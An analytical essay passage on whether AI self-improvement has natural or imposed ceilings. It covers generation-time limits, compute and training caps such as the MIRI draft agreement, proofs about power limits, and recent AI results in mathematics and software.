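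### Where would self-improvement stop?

A self-improving AI might stop improving far below the limits of physics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several possible ceilings. The best silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network much worse than the best possible program. An AI may lack data about skills that nobody has written down. It may also have a flaw from the start that prevents it from reaching these ceilings. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level, but does not estimate any of the ceilings.

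Ord shows that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder than many models suggest. Those models treat improvement as continuous, but in practice each AI has to design, train and test the next, which takes some time. Ord calls this the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite too.

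Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time and their gains add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/2ⁿ years, infinitely many generations fit into one year, and a constant gain from each is enough to make capability infinite.

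In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed stays finite. But the researchers would reach that minimum after five doublings, in just under four years, and speed would then grow 4,096-fold in the next twelve months. Ruling out infinite growth therefore doesn't establish a low ceiling.

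### Could a cap on computing create the bound?

Where there is no natural ceiling, governments could try to impose one. Suppose a treaty allowed all the world's AI a total of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP over ten years. If AI used each operation no more effectively than a brain does, it could do no more thinking than the team of experts. The allowance averages 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which today's chips could supply with about 700 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre could supply about 1,500 times as much. If the estimate of the brain's computation is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the cap.

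The condition that AI uses each operation no better than a brain does will eventually fail if algorithms keep improving. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and that a more recent estimate is sixfold. They put the efficiency gains in running models at about threefold a year. Suppose that AI starts the ten years as efficient as a brain and then improves threefold each year. Under an unchanged cap, it would do the work of about 3,000 such teams over the decade, most of it in the last year or two.

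A compute cap that allowed for all future software would be extremely low. The range that Forethought uses goes up to software 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. If software could become that efficient, the cap would have to be 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the whole decade. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use that up in less than four minutes.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement that would instead limit training, prohibiting runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is also Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. The limit therefore works only while AI learns much less efficiently than people do, because an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could reach adult human ability without exceeding it.

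If training became three times as efficient each year, the lower of the rates that Genewein and colleagues give, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve as much as a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the higher rate, sixfold a year, it would achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today. To offset the higher rate, governments would have to lower the limit to about 10²⁰ FLOP by then. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could exceed that limit in a day and a half, so inspectors would have to track individual chips.

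The MIRI draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence, to prevent this erosion. A cap alone might slow the research. Over the decade in which algorithms improved so fast, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, which gave researchers more room to test ideas. Nobody knows how much slower progress would be without that growth. But researchers can work out some improvements on paper or test them on small models, and this work is much harder to detect than a data centre.

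### Proofs that power limits prevent runaway growth

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* tries to prove what limits on power and bandwidth can achieve. Let I stand for an AI's capability. The paper first shows that if I always grows at a rate of at least a × Iᵖ, with p greater than 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting value. If I₀ and a are both 1 and we measure time in years, this is one year for p = 2 and ten years for p = 1.1.

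Its main theorem about physical limits assumes that

growth rate of I ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t).

φ(t) is the cap described earlier, a facility's maximum rate of erasure times an assumed gain in capability per bit. Slow memory or communication can reduce it further. Φ(I) describes how an AI's existing capability, I, multiplies its gains. The theorem is that I cannot become infinite in a finite time if Φ(I) grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. To prove it, we divide both sides by Φ(I) and integrate over time. An infinite I would make the left side infinite, but the right side stays finite because the facility's power is limited.

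The result depends heavily on Φ. Suppose that the power limit keeps φ at 1 per year and that I starts at 1. If Φ(I) = I, capability can grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, which satisfies the theorem but still allows a 22,000-fold increase in ten years. If Φ(I) = I², the same power limit allows capability to become infinite after one year. So the power limit prevents runaway growth only if more capable AIs don't get too much better at turning erased bits into further capability, and no law of physics guarantees that.

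The paper suggests checking this condition by recording how fast capability grows at each level the AI reaches. Ord objects that nobody can tell from a finite period whether growth will run away, because that depends on what happens at levels the AI has not reached. A power limit could still be useful. With Φ(I) = I, halving φ would reduce the largest possible increase over ten years from 22,000-fold to about 150-fold. Inspectors can also measure electricity much more easily than intelligence.

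The choice of scale causes another difficulty. The paper measures capability by how far an AI reduces its errors on a set of tests, with one unit for each reduction by a factor of e. If today's errors are ten times the lowest possible level, no AI can gain more than ln 10, or about 2.3 units. Infinite capability is therefore impossible on this scale however much power the AI uses, provided that the minimum is correct. But an AI that reached the maximum might still be far more capable than any institution at tasks the tests don't cover.

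### AI against expert groups today

Any valid upper bound on AI has to lie above what existing systems have done. In mathematics, they have begun to do things that whole research fields had not managed. Besides the claimed refutations of ETH, a conjecture from 1999, Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The proof concludes that this can happen in a fluid with an outside force acting on it.

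Genewein and colleagues also cite a proposed, computer-checkable proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture implies that, if we ignore a small fraction of inputs, quantum computers can greatly reduce the number of times an algorithm consults its input only on problems with special structure. If the proof is correct, AI has helped to establish a new upper bound on computers.

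These results do not show that AI can outperform our team of 30,000. Hundreds of papers relied on ETH, but far fewer people spent years trying to refute it, and no institution assigned tens of thousands of experts to the question for a decade. Companies also publicise their successes more than their failed attempts. OpenAI has released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, but warns that the others may contain errors.

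Mathematics may also suit current AI unusually well. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists. Genewein and colleagues also list achievements in software, where programs can test much of the work. One AI system translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A ministry's work includes negotiating treaties and managing people, and a computer cannot check the results.

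What AI can do now will probably become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. On problems where AI already matches a large research group, people could then run the equivalent of thousands of such groups at once, even if the best AI never improved.
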